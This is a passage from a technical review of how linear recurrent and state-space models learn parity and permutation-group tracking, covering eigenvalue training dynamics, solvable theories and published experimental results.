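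Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that the starting weights can decide whether an ordinary feedforward network, which sees all d bits at once, learns parity. The usual hardness arguments for parity rely on the number of possible subsets of relevant bits, so they don't apply when all bits count and there is only one function to learn. Even so, a two-layer network whose first-layer weights start as random Gaussian numbers does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps, given slightly noisy gradients and a particular loss. If those weights start at 1 or -1, chosen at random, the network learns parity perfectly in polynomial time, even when the starting values are perturbed by up to order 1/d.

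The proof by Abbe and colleagues shows that a network cannot learn if, at the start of training, its average gradient on the true labels is almost identical to its average gradient on random labels. In the one-number model, the difference between these gradients is the second term of the slope, T((1-a)/2)^(T-1). This term is tiny unless a is already well below zero, so comparing the gradients identifies the same bad starting points as the direct calculation, although the theorem doesn't cover recurrent networks.

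### Solutions present before training

A wide network has many eigenvalues, and some may be suitable from the start. Proposition 3 of Ebrahimi and Memisevic considers the extreme case, where the recurrence is frozen and only a linear readout is trained. Their network has H coordinates, real diagonal transitions drawn at random, and no additive input term. They state that it learns parity for any sequence length with probability 1 - 2^(-H) from two training examples, one even and one odd.

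The proof is based on the signs of the multipliers. Each coordinate has one multiplier for 0 and one for 1, and each multiplier is equally likely to be positive or negative. The two have opposite signs with probability ½. If the multiplier for 1 is the negative one, the coordinate changes sign with every 1, so its sign gives the parity of the ones. If the multiplier for 0 is negative, the sign gives the parity of the zeros, which determines the parity of the ones once the length is known. The probability that none of the H coordinates has multipliers with opposite signs is 2^(-H).

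That last case weakens the claim about arbitrary lengths. A readout that has learned to use the parity of zeros on strings of even length gives the wrong answer on every string of odd length. A remark after the proof allows for this. A simple sign readout that works at all lengths needs at least one coordinate of the first kind. Each coordinate is of that kind with probability ¼, so the chance of having at least one is 1 - (3/4)^H. For H = 16 this is 99.0 per cent, compared with 99.998 per cent from the main formula. Both probabilities are very close to 1 at the widths people use in practice.

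Ebrahimi and Memisevic also tested the frozen network. After training on two examples, it scored perfectly on strings of length 400 in the best run across three seeds and two learning rates. With an additive input term that depended on the token, the score never rose above 0.07, even with 100 examples. This makes sense if the random multipliers are smaller than 1 in size, because the product that carries the parity then shrinks towards zero while the additive term keeps adding contributions of ordinary size, which outweigh it. The training lengths of 10, 20 and 50 and the test length of 400 are all even. If the training strings had exactly those lengths, both kinds of coordinate would pass, so the test can't separate the two probabilities.

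The proposition shows that a parity solution can exist without any training of the recurrence, but not that gradient descent finds the right readout quickly. A coordinate that is multiplied by 0.5 or -0.5 at each bit has the correct sign after 40 bits, but its size is about 10⁻¹², and the gradient that reaches its readout weight is equally small. The loss would then still plateau, but because of slow learning in the readout instead of the recurrence. If the recurrence has no additive term, the network can avoid this by rescaling its state as it reads the bits, because multiplying the whole state by a positive constant changes no signs.

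Standard layers start with less variety than this random network. In extended DeltaNet, the initial β values scatter around 1, so some heads (the parallel copies of the recurrence within a layer) should start with slightly negative eigenvalues. At T = 40, starting at -0.1 instead of 0 shortens the time to leave the plateau by a factor of 37. Leaving it still takes about ten million units of time, so width helps less than including a few short strings in the training data.

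### A theory for nonlinear networks

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, have a theory of how recurrent networks learn running parity by gradient descent, but it is for nonlinear networks. They trained a single ReLU layer of 100 units on all strings up to length 10. At first the network gave each string its own state, and the states formed a branching tree. Later, states merged until only finitely many remained, and the loss fell at the same time for all tested lengths up to 10,000.

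One explanation relies on continuity. If two strings need the same answer under every continuation, and their states are already close, moving the states together can be the quickest way to reduce the error. The theory predicts that states merge this way only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. In experiments, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect as those conditions were met, although every network had fitted its training set.

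Van Rossem and Saxe assume that training can move the state of each string more or less freely. This doesn't hold for the one-number linear network, whose states after one and three ones are a and a³, where a is the eigenvalue. These are equal only if a is 0, 1 or -1, and of these only -1 keeps odd counts apart from even ones. The states therefore merge by parity only when a is exactly -1, and a sigmoid parameterization reaches that value only by rounding.

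## What do exactly solvable theories say about how eigenvalues move in training?

Two theories from 2025 describe how the eigenvalues of a linear recurrent network move throughout training. In both, the eigenvalues move continuously, even when the loss drops suddenly. But both theories assume that the network applies the same transition matrix at every step, while parity needs a matrix that depends on the token and has the eigenvalue -1 for one of the tokens. The dependence on the token is an important difference because it weakens the signal that starts the eigenvalue moving, whereas the minus sign has little effect.

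### Learning to integrate

Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, train a network to keep a running total of a random signal x(t) while gradually forgetting old values. The network runs in continuous time. Leaving out scale factors, it computes

dh/dt = -h + W h + w_in x(t),  y = w_out · h.

Here h is the state, W is the matrix of recurrent weights, the vector w_in feeds the signal into the state, and the vector w_out reads the output y from it. The target output gives the signal's value from t time units ago a weight of e^(-c\*t), so a small forgetting rate c\* means a long memory. If W has an eigenvalue 1 - c, one component of the state decays as e^(-ct). The network can therefore solve the task with a single eigenvalue at 1 - c\*, which is close to 1 when the memory is long.

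The weights start as random numbers, and the eigenvalues of W fill a disc of radius σ around zero, known as the bulk. If σ is small, training has two stages. In the first, w_in and w_out each grow in proportion to the other, so they soon point in the same direction. Together they strengthen W along that direction, and one eigenvalue, the outlier, leaves the bulk at about training time

s = ((1 + c\*)/2) · ln(1 + 4(1 + c\*)/σ).

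For c\* = 0.2, the wait is 1.9 units at σ = 0.2 and 3.3 units at σ = 0.02, so making the initial weights ten times smaller less than doubles it.

In the second stage the bulk hardly moves, and two numbers describe the network: the decay rate c of the outlier's component, and the common strength u of w_in and w_out. The network responds to a brief pulse with u²e^(-ct), and the loss is the squared difference between this response and e^(-c\*t), integrated over time:

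L = u⁴/(2c) - 2u²/(c + c\*) + 1/(2c\*).

Gradient descent with small steps then gives

dc/ds = u² · [u²/(2c²) - 2/(c + c\*)²],
du/ds = -u · [u²/c - 2/(c + c\*)],

which settle at u = 1 and c = c\*.

The divisions by c make the learning curve sharp. A component with decay rate c affects the output for a time of about 1/c, so the smaller c becomes, the more a further change in it matters. To isolate this effect, Bordelon and colleagues fix u at 1 and let c\* approach zero. The first equation becomes dc/ds = -3/(2c²), with the solution

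c(s) = (c(0)³ - 9s/2)^(1/3).

So c reaches zero after a finite time, 2c(0)³/9, and changes fastest just before then. In a feedforward linear network, by contrast, a component of strength m with target m\* changes at a rate proportional to m(m\* - m), so it slows again near the target and traces a sigmoid.

The table applies the equation for c to a long memory (c\* = 0.01), with u fixed at 1 and c starting at 1. Training time is measured until c is within 1 per cent of its target.

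| Outlier eigenvalue, 1 - c | Share of training time used | Loss relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 76% |
| 0.95 | 99.97% | 55% |
| 0.98 | 99.99% | 17% |

As in the one-number parity calculation, the loss barely changes while the eigenvalue covers half its path. The eigenvalue moves continuously, but it covers the last tenth of the path so fast that it would appear to jump if measured only occasionally. Close to the target, the remaining gap shrinks at the rate 1/(2c\*³), which is 500,000 for c\* = 0.01. Plain gradient descent is then stable only with a learning rate below 4c\*³, which is four millionths for the same c\*.

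In simulations with 250 units, the reduced equations closely matched the outlier's measured path for c\* = 0.2 and σ = 0.2. The simulations computed the average loss exactly instead of sampling signals, so they did not test the effect of random batches. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) find that noise from random batches does not fundamentally change the stage-by-stage course of learning in feedforward deep linear networks.

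### When eigenvalues stay put, and when they collide

The task can be solved without the outlier, which appears because of how gradient descent works from small weights. Bordelon and colleagues construct a chain of 50 units, each passing its signal only to the next, that solves the c\* = 0.2 task with a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Every eigenvalue of the chain's W is zero. A low loss on a memory task therefore doesn't prove that the network has a slow eigenvalue.

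With large initial weights, the eigenvalues may not need to move either. If the target eigenvalue 1 - c\* already lies inside the initial disc, a very wide network can fit the task by recombining the decay rates it started with. Researchers call this lazy learning, as opposed to the rich learning that produces an outlier. In a simulation with σ = 0.98 and a target eigenvalue of 0.7, no eigenvalue moved visibly.

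State-space models can also do well on practical tasks without moving their eigenvalues. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) reports that models with fixed eigenvalues matched or exceeded trained ones on text, retrieval and image benchmarks. Training lengthened the memory of poorly initialised models, but never beyond that of untrained, well-initialised models. Lazy learning would not be enough for a fixed-transition network that needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 or -1, since a stable random start gives every eigenvalue a magnitude below 1.

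Complex eigenvalues follow more complicated paths. Bordelon and colleagues also train networks on an oscillating target, e^(-c\*t)·cos(ω\*t), which requires the eigenvalue pair 1 - c\* ± iω\*. From very small weights, one outlier emerges along the negative real axis, followed by a second. The two collide, leave the axis and continue as a complex pair. The network switches abruptly from decay to oscillation, although each eigenvalue moves continuously. The theory does not predict how this pair emerges, but it reproduces the later motion with a two-unit network if the pair starts outside the bulk. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) replicates the main finding, that a complex pair leaves the bulk and converges to the target. With three target decay rates, the outliers collide, separate and collide again, and no reduced theory yet describes this motion.

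### A separate equation for each mode

Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, work in discrete time and allow targets other than exponential forgetting. Their network reads T inputs and gives one output at the end. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with each other, and that the network's weight matrices share their singular vectors or eigenvectors with the correlations between inputs and target. The problem then splits into independent modes. For one mode, training lowers the energy

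E = (1/2τ) · Σ_i (s_i - g λ^(T-i))², with i running from 1 to T.

Here s_i is the strength of the correlation between input i and the target, λ is the mode's recurrent eigenvalue (or singular value), g is the product of its input and output weights, and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The network has to match T correlations with only two numbers. The eigenvalue changes according to

τ dλ/ds = Σ_i (T - i) g λ^(T-i-1) (s_i - g λ^(T-i)).

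If λ starts below 1, its powers shrink the contributions of early inputs, so networks learn faster when the correlations are large and come late in the sequence. Proca and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks of seven steps. In the first, the correlations double at each step and end at 1.1. In the second, they shrink by a factor of 1.1 at each step and end at 0.5. The network learns the first task faster, even though its correlations add up to 2.2, compared with 4.7 for the second.

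Expanding the square in E isolates a term that does not depend on the task:

(g²/2τ) · (1 - λ^(2T))/(1 - λ²).

It measures the size of the network's output and pulls both g and λ towards zero. If a mode's correlations are weak, or no single λ fits them well, this pull can dominate and eliminate recurrence in that mode. The recurrent matrix then has low rank, meaning it acts in only a few directions.

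The clearest example is a task in which only the first and last inputs matter. When the first input's correlation with the target, s_1, is small relative to the last input's, s_T, the best solution ignores the first input and sets λ to zero. For T = 3, λ grows smoothly from zero once s_1/s_T passes ½. For longer sequences, it jumps from zero when the ratio is near 1, according to an approximate analysis. This jump is between the final solutions of slightly different tasks, so it does not show that an eigenvalue jumps during training.

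Proca and colleagues compared the theory with simulated training. When they froze λ, an exact formula for g matched the simulation, and when they froze g, a step-by-step approximation for λ matched it too. They then dropped the assumptions about inputs and alignment and trained networks from small random weights to output the sum or the mean of noisy signals. The networks converged to the predicted values, with λ near 1 for both tasks and g equal to 1 for the sum and 1/T for the mean.

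The sum and mean tasks show that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail at other lengths. Zero loss requires s_i = δr^(T-i) for some constants δ and r, and the solution is then λ = r and g = δ. For the sum, r = 1 and δ = 1 at every length, so a network trained on four inputs also works on 100. For the mean, δ = 1/T, so a network trained on four inputs still divides by four when given 100, and its output is 25 times too large.

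Parity has a solution that is correct at every length, so this mechanism cannot explain why networks fail to extrapolate on it. In the theory, zero loss at a fixed T also determines λ and g. But a network with token-dependent transitions and a nonlinear decoder is less constrained, and can fit short strings by counting the ones.

### From +1 to -1, and from one matrix to two

The eigenvalue version of Proca and colleagues' theory lets λ be negative or complex, so it can describe a network that learns λ = -1. The task that requires this value is computing the alternating sum x_T - x_(T-1) + x_(T-2) - …. Reversing the signs of λ and of every second correlation leaves E unchanged, so λ moves from -0.1 to -1 in this task exactly as it moves from 0.1 to 1 in the original task, but with the opposite sign.

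If λ starts positive, it has to cross zero to reach -1, but it does not stall there. Its speed at λ = 0 is g·s_(T-1)/τ, which doesn't depend on sequence length. Proca and colleagues found slower learning for eigenvalues farther from the starting point, such as one at an angle of 225°, but the effect is small when the initial weights are small.

The sign matters more in continuous time, where a real eigenvalue 1 - c multiplies its component by e^(-c) in each unit of time, which is always positive. To flip the sign once per unit, the network needs a complex pair of eigenvalues with ω\* = π. The equations for the integrator's single outlier therefore have no counterpart with the sign reversed, and the harder theory of the oscillator applies. Mamba has the same restriction in its original range, because its multipliers there are also exponentials of real numbers.

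Making the transitions depend on the token changes the problem much more. Suppose the bits are random and coded as 1 and -1. In any string of two or more bits, each single bit is independent of the parity of the whole string, so every correlation s_i is zero. The only term left in E is the pull towards zero, so a fixed-transition network with a linear readout learns to output zero.

Token-dependent transitions do provide a signal, but it starts out very weak. Near λ = 0, the gradient comes almost entirely from terms that contain λ to the first power. In integration, the second-to-last input supplies such a term at full strength on every sequence, but in the one-number parity network, only T of the 2^T strings supply one. In the integration theory, the time until the outlier eigenvalue appears grows with the logarithm of 1/σ and stays finite as the memory becomes infinitely long, but for parity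 with a single label at the end, the wait grows exponentially with T.

The sharpness near the solution carries over, since any long memory produces it, whatever the sign of the eigenvalue. The split into modes carries over only in part. The transition matrices for parity or Z3 can share a full set of eigenvectors because these groups are abelian, but those for S3 cannot all do so, since matrices that share a full set of eigenvectors commute and S3 is not abelian.

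### Learning a group one representation at a time

For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, the natural counterpart of a mode is an irreducible representation, or irrep, which represents the group elements as matrices that no single change of coordinates can split into smaller blocks. S3 has three irreps: the trivial one, which sends every element to 1; the sign, which sends every swap to -1; and a set of 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect a triangle.

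Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that a two-layer feedforward network learns these irreps one at a time. The network sees all k group elements at once, applies a polynomial of degree k, and starts from vanishingly small weights. Its loss falls in steps. During each plateau, inactive units slowly align with one irrep, and when they become active the loss drops. The proof assumes that the active units then stay aligned, which the experiments support. The next irrep ρ to be learned is the one with the highest score

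‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C n)^((k-1)/2).

Here ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the strength of the irrep ρ in the numerical code for the group elements, n is the size of ρ's matrices, and C is 1 if ρ is real and 2 if it is complex.

If the code expresses all irreps equally, the network learns the smaller ones first. For S3, the sign scores 1 and the triangle irrep scores 2^(-(k-1)/2), which is 0.71 for two elements and 0.04 for ten. So the network first learns whether the permutation is even or odd, and this preference is stronger for longer sequences. The second layer of the hand-built solution for S3 also needs the sign to choose the direction of each turn. The theorem does not cover recurrent networks, but it gives some reason to expect them to learn the sign first.

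The two-layer network also needs a width that grows exponentially with k. Marchetti and colleagues construct a recurrent network that avoids this by combining one element at a time. It squares the sum of a state term and a token term. The square contains the product of the two terms, so the token term multiplies the state term, much as a token-dependent transition multiplies the state. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. In an experiment on products of two cyclic groups, trained recurrent networks learned irreps one at a time, and their recurrent weights became roughly block-diagonal, with one block per irrep. Those groups are abelian, so the experiment does not show whether the same happens for S3.

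### Theories of selective models

Several recent theories analyse the training of Mamba-like models, whose transitions depend on the token, but they simplify or restrict the part that matters for parity. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) fixes at zero the weights that make the step size depend on the token, so every token gets the same transition. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) assumes that forgetting is negligible. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) bounds the size of the gradient, which limits how fast the weights change but doesn't determine where they go.

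Two other works do track the gates during training. Gates are the token-dependent factors that control what stays in the state. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) divides the gates' training into two phases. The gates it studies are sigmoids, so they stay between 0 and 1 and cannot flip a sign.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) starts the gating weights at zero, so all tokens begin with the same transition. This is a bad start for parity, because equal multipliers never separate. In the paper's task, however, some tokens indicate the correct label and others the wrong one. The first gradient step is proportional to the difference between the counts of these two kinds of token, so their transitions can begin to separate immediately. Parity has no such difference, because no token favours either answer.

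*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) leaves a full derivation for selective models to future work and lists three obstacles. First, gradients have to pass back through the recurrence. Second, the model computes its token-dependent quantities from shared weights, so they change together. Third, the state is continuous, so the paper's analogy between attention and expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables, may need adapting.

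The gated deep linear networks described in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) could offer a way around the problem of shared weights. In these networks, a fixed rule determines which weights the network uses for each input. With those weights selected, the network is linear, so the methods for linear networks still work. A recurrence with freely trained matrices A(0) and A(1) has this form, because the string alone determines the order in which the matrices act. The one-number parity network is the smallest example. In Mamba and DeltaNet, by contrast, the map from tokens to transitions has its own trained weights, often shared between tokens, so a step that improves the matrix for 1 can also change the matrix for 0.

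## What do training runs on parity and permutation groups show?

Networks with the extended eigenvalue range learn parity reliably, so the plateaus in the one-number calculation don't stop real training. Permutation groups are harder to learn. Several networks that can represent a group in principle never learned it from an ordinary random start, and in two cases training succeeded after researchers set the initial weights close to a known solution. Most of the published numbers were measured after training ended, so they are more useful for seeing which runs succeeded than for understanding how those networks learned.

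### Parity

Grazzi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on parity strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 40 to 256 bits. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, with 1,024 freshly sampled strings per step. They tried several learning rates, with three random seeds for each, and kept the rate with the best median score. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Best of three seeds | Median |
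|---|---|---|
| Mamba, range [0,1] | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mamba, range [-1,1] | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeltaNet, range [0,1] | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| DeltaNet, range [-1,1] | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| sLSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two versions of Mamba differ only in their eigenvalue range, as do the two versions of DeltaNet, so the range must account for the difference in scores. The successes were not lucky, since a high median means that at least two of the three seeds did well at the chosen learning rate. The transformer scored near zero because it failed on strings longer than those in training, though it was almost perfect on strings up to the training length.

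Short strings probably kept these runs from getting stuck, as in the one-number calculation. If all lengths from 3 to 40 are equally common, about 27 strings in each batch contain exactly one 1, which means they give a gradient even at an eigenvalue of 0. If every string had 40 bits, a run of 102 million strings would probably contain no such strings.

Shakerinava and colleagues got the same result with a curriculum that increased string length from 2 to 60. With either one or two layers, Mamba with the extended range was still more than 90 per cent accurate on strings of 1,000 bits, while Mamba with the original range did not extrapolate.

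### A learning curve for accuracy

Grazzi and colleagues also plot parity accuracy against training steps for a diagonal network in both ranges, with three seeds. According to the caption, the network does no better than random guessing in the original range and reaches a perfect score in the extended range. Judging by the markings on the axis, it reaches that score within roughly 20,000 steps, a fifth of the length of the main runs.

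Accuracy can jump when an eigenvalue crosses zero, even if the eigenvalue moves smoothly, so a steep rise in such an accuracy curve would not prove that the eigenvalue moved suddenly. A gradual rise would also be ambiguous if the curve averaged several seeds. For example, if accuracy jumped at a different time in each of three runs, the average would rise in three smaller steps and look much smoother than any single run.

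The plot also can't show when the network learned to fit its training data, because it measures accuracy on strings of 40 to 256 bits. A network that counts ones can fit shorter strings while still guessing on strings this long. Telling these possibilities apart would require the training loss, the accuracy at each length and the eigenvalues, all from the same seed and on the same time axis.

### Tokens that move more objects

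In the standard S5 task, any of the 120 permutations can appear as a token, but DeltaNet's single Householder factor can carry out only 11 of them (the identity and the ten swaps). Grazzi and colleagues therefore built easier versions of the task. They trained on 1.6 million sequences for 100 epochs, or about 310,000 steps, with the correct running product as the label. They measured the share of sequences in which every answer was correct.

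| Permutations used as tokens | Number of them | Result for DeltaNet, range [-1,1] |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and swaps | 11 | One layer learns the task fully |
| Those that move at most three objects | 31 | Five layers extrapolate well |
| All, each followed by three filler tokens | 120 | Five layers extrapolate to about 50 permutations |
| All, with no filler | 120 | Five layers do not fit the training length |

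All four versions have the same number of states to track and differ only in the complexity of a single update. The eigenvalue range mattered here too. On the version with only swaps, five layers of DeltaNet in the original range extrapolated only slightly past the training length, while a single layer in the extended range learned the task. Mamba did poorly on all four versions in both ranges.

The filler tokens help because they give DeltaNet four steps for each permutation, which provide enough Householder factors to represent any element of S5. But the filler token is always the same, so an earlier layer has to pass on the most recent permutation. Training sequences in this version had 64 tokens, or 16 permutations, and the best network stayed accurate up to about 200 tokens.

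Without filler, every model's sequence accuracy fell to zero before length 30. The training sequences had 32 tokens, so the networks had failed to learn the sequences they were trained on, rather than failing to extrapolate to longer ones. In theory four layers of DeltaNet can track S5, though the construction may need wider layers than these networks had.

The number of Householder factors can't be the only obstacle. Grazzi and colleagues also tested a one-layer network that learned an unrestricted 32 × 32 transition matrix for each token, so it could represent S5 exactly, but in some versions of the task its accuracy still dropped quickly beyond a certain length. They suspect that the learned matrices slightly stretched or shrank parts of the state. A direction that shrinks by 1 per cent per step relative to the others still keeps 72 per cent of its relative size after 32 steps, so training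 on 32 tokens puts little pressure on the network to correct such an error.

In *DeltaProduct*, Siems and colleagues gave each token more factors instead of more steps. They trained one-layer networks on sequences of 128 permutations. The networks needed two factors for S3, and two were also enough for S4 and A5, as expected from the geometry of the cube and the dodecahedron. Networks with more factors generally extrapolated further.

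*Complex KDA* includes a more controlled comparison. Siems and colleagues extended the range of Kimi Delta Attention's Householder factor, its diagonal gate, both, or neither. They trained one-layer networks on sequences of up to 32 permutations and reported the best of three seeds. Only the version with both extensions extrapolated well on S3 and S4, although its accuracy on S4 declined at long lengths. It is also the only version whose transition matrices can have complex eigenvalues.

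### Learning only part of a group

The versions of Kimi Delta Attention with only one extension did learn something about S3. At long lengths their scaled accuracy was about 0.2, the score of a network that tracks only whether the permutation is even or odd. S3 has three even and three odd elements, so guessing among those with the right parity is correct ⅓ of the time, compared with ⅙ for guessing among all six. Scaling accuracy so that ⅙ becomes 0 and 1 stays 1 turns ⅓ into 0.2. Siems and colleagues also interpret the score this way.

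This result could mean that the networks learn the sign of a permutation first, as Marchetti and colleagues proved for a two-layer feedforward network. But the sign may also be the most these networks can track on long sequences, because a single layer with only real eigenvalues can't count to three at arbitrary length. Accuracy after training can't distinguish between these explanations. If the accuracy of a network with both extensions stayed near 0.2 for a while during training before rising further, that would suggest the network learned the sign first.

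Partial solutions also matter when interpreting the results in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026). Its model is a relative of DeltaNet that controls separately what it erases from the state and what it writes. The paper trained several architectures on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of 512, with the same depth, state size and optimiser settings for all. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds, except in the second row, which is calculated for a network that tracks only the permutation's sign.

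| Model | S3 | S4 | A5 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Sign known, rest guessed | 33.3 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, range [0,1] | 18.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended range | 45.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, extended β | 52.4 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, extended range | 74.2 | 28.6 | 9.7 | 2.8 |

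Extending the range raised Gated DeltaNet-2's accuracy on S3 from barely above guessing to 74 per cent. But no model in the table tracks any of the groups reliably at four times the training length. On S5, only the best model is more accurate than a network that tracks just the permutation's sign.

Mamba-3, a successor to Mamba, can rotate parts of its state and so has complex eigenvalues, but it did worse than every model with an extended range. Its rotations act on fixed planes and therefore commute, so one layer cannot track S3. Gated DeltaNet-2 did best, even though Siems and colleagues show in *Complex KDA* that its single-token transitions have only real eigenvalues. It must combine several layers to track S3. Complex eigenvalues in individual matrices are therefore a poor predictor of success in multilayer networks.

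For Gated DeltaNet-2 on S3, the standard deviation across the three seeds was 1.8 points. It would have been far larger if some networks had learned S3 perfectly while others stayed at chance. For example, two perfect runs and one at chance have a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 48. So all three networks must have learned something useful and then lost accuracy on long sequences to a similar degree.

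On addition modulo 60, Grazzi and colleagues found that Mamba with the extended range did better than DeltaNet, even though Mamba's layers are real and diagonal, and no stack of such layers can count modulo 60 at arbitrary length. They trained each model with only one seed, and none of the models extrapolated very well. They conjecture that the networks learned shortcuts that work on short sequences. If so, ranking networks by accuracy near the training length could put one that can never learn the task above one that could.

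### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Shakerinava and colleagues tested how much of their theory of diagonal networks carries over to training. The most important model in their experiments is the Adaptive Unitary SSM (AUSSM), a diagonal network whose complex multipliers all have size 1, so training only needs to find their angles. In theory, one layer can track any abelian group, and two layers can track S3 and A4 (the group of even permutations of four objects).

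The networks trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens, with the curriculum described above. The table gives the longest test sequence, up to 1,000 tokens, on which a model was more than 90 per cent accurate. A dash means the model did not reach 100 tokens. Z2 × Z4 is a pair of counters, one modulo 2 and one modulo 4, and Z3 × Z6 is a pair modulo 3 and modulo 6.

| Group | Mamba [-1,1], 1 layer | Mamba [-1,1], 2 layers | AUSSM, 1 layer | AUSSM, 2 layers | Nonlinear RNN, 1 layer |
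|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Z6 | – | – | 940 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Z24 | – | – | 260 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Z60 | – | – | 240 | – | – |
| Z2 × Z4 | – | 360 | 200 | – | 1,000 |
| Z3 × Z6 | – | – | 200 | 200 | – |
| S3 | – | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| A4 | – | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| A5 | – | – | – | – | – |

Most of the table agrees with the theory. One layer of AUSSM learned all six abelian groups. One layer of Mamba with the extended range learned only parity, and adding a second layer let it learn Z2 × Z4 as well. Z2 × Z4 is the only other group in the table that two such layers can represent, because real diagonal layers can count modulo powers of two if there are enough of them. In this case, training did find a solution that used both layers.

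Two-layer AUSSM did not learn S3 or A4. Each entry is the best of 81 runs, which cover every combination of three state sizes, three learning rates, three learning-rate schedules and three seeds. If each run had even a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The failure on S3 is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure on three seeds would be. The nonlinear network learned S3 from the same curriculum, so the training data contained enough information.

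A second layer also made AUSSM worse on groups that one layer can handle. On parity, the longest sequences it could handle fell from 1,000 tokens to 200, and it no longer extrapolated on Z60 or Z2 × Z4. In principle, the extra layer could have passed its input through unchanged. A simplified AUSSM without the additive input term learned all six abelian groups at both depths, so adding a layer does not always cause this decline.

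DeltaNet shows a similar gap on S3. Two layers can represent a solution, but in the *DeltaProduct* experiments, Siems and colleagues found that training needed three. The third layer may make a solution easier to find or allow a different one, and the accuracy scores don't show which.

A two-layer AUSSM did learn S3 and extrapolate when Shakerinava and colleagues initialized it close enough to their hand-built solution. 32-bit arithmetic is therefore precise enough for the solution, and the remaining difficulty is getting close to it during training.

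Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that the solution has a basin of attraction, a region of weights from which training leads to the solution. They contrast this with transformers, for which Hahn and Rofin had found that solutions to similar problems are isolated points in the space of weights. How much the basin helps in practice depends on its size, because random initial weights might almost never fall inside a small one.

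The curriculum may also have helped less with S3 than it does with parity. In the one-number parity network, even the shortest strings push the eigenvalue towards the value required for long strings. But there are only 36 sequences of two elements of S3 and 216 of three, and a wide network can fit so few cases without learning the rule. Fitting them this way could leave the weights in a region that doesn't lead to the two-layer solution. This is a conjecture, and checking it would require recording both layers' angles as the training sequences get longer.

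Siems and colleagues report a second case in *Complex KDA*. One layer of their model can track A5, but it failed to learn to do so with standard training. A smaller version, started near a hand-built solution with all its weights trainable, learned the task and extrapolated. That version also had a different architecture and training schedule, so the starting point may not fully explain its success.

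The hand-built solution for A5 describes rotations by quaternions, which are lists of four numbers, because one transition of this model can produce a general three-dimensional rotation only if one coordinate of the rotation axis is zero. For S4, the cube can be oriented so that every axis needed meets this condition, but no orientation of the dodecahedron works for A5. Two opposite quaternions stand for the same rotation, so the decoder has to treat them as equal. DeltaProduct with two factors can produce any three-dimensional rotation directly, and it learned A5 without a special starting point. The two experiments used different training lengths and settings, but they suggest that architectures able to track the same group can differ in how easily training finds a solution.

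A less drastic change to the starting conditions may also help. Standard Kimi Delta Attention passes its keys through a function called SiLU, which Siems and colleagues removed for their group experiments. SiLU never outputs a value below about -0.28, which biases the keys towards positive entries and makes them more alike. In the two-number parity calculation, tokens that start with similar transitions take much longer to separate, so this bias could slow training even though every key direction remains possible.

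### Differences between seeds

When Grazzi and colleagues trained five-layer DeltaNet on S5 with filler tokens, one of the three runs did not reach good accuracy. The runs used the same training data and differed only in their initial weights and batch order. Accuracy still varied between runs even though the researchers had lengthened training and enlarged the dataset to reduce this variation.

Results varied more between seeds on arithmetic modulo 5, where the network reads expressions such as 2 - 3 - 3 × 2 and gives the result. DeltaNet in the extended range scored 0.97 with its best seed and 0.83 at the median. The nonlinear sLSTM scored 0.79 with its best and only 0.12 at the median, although its developers had earlier reported a perfect score on the same task. Nonlinear recurrent networks can therefore be sensitive to the seed too.

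Reporting only the best of three seeds can hide such differences. If a network succeeds in one run out of three on average, at least one of three runs will succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The S3 and S4 results in *Complex KDA* therefore show that training can find a solution, but not how often it does. A failure is more convincing when only the best run is reported, because every run must have failed.

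Final scores also can't show whether unsuccessful seeds were stuck or just slow. In the one-number calculation, a small difference in the starting eigenvalue can make the waiting time many times longer or shorter, so some runs counted as failures might have succeeded with more steps. Knowing the step at which each seed's accuracy first rose would help settle this. In *Complex KDA*, Siems and colleagues tracked the share of complex eigenvalues through training, but in language models rather than networks trained on groups.

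### Curricula and sparse labels

Most of these experiments give the network the correct running product at every step. Ordinary text rarely provides this, so the Python traces in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* are a more realistic test. Their print statements show only part of the state, because if they showed all of it, a model could ignore everything before the latest print.

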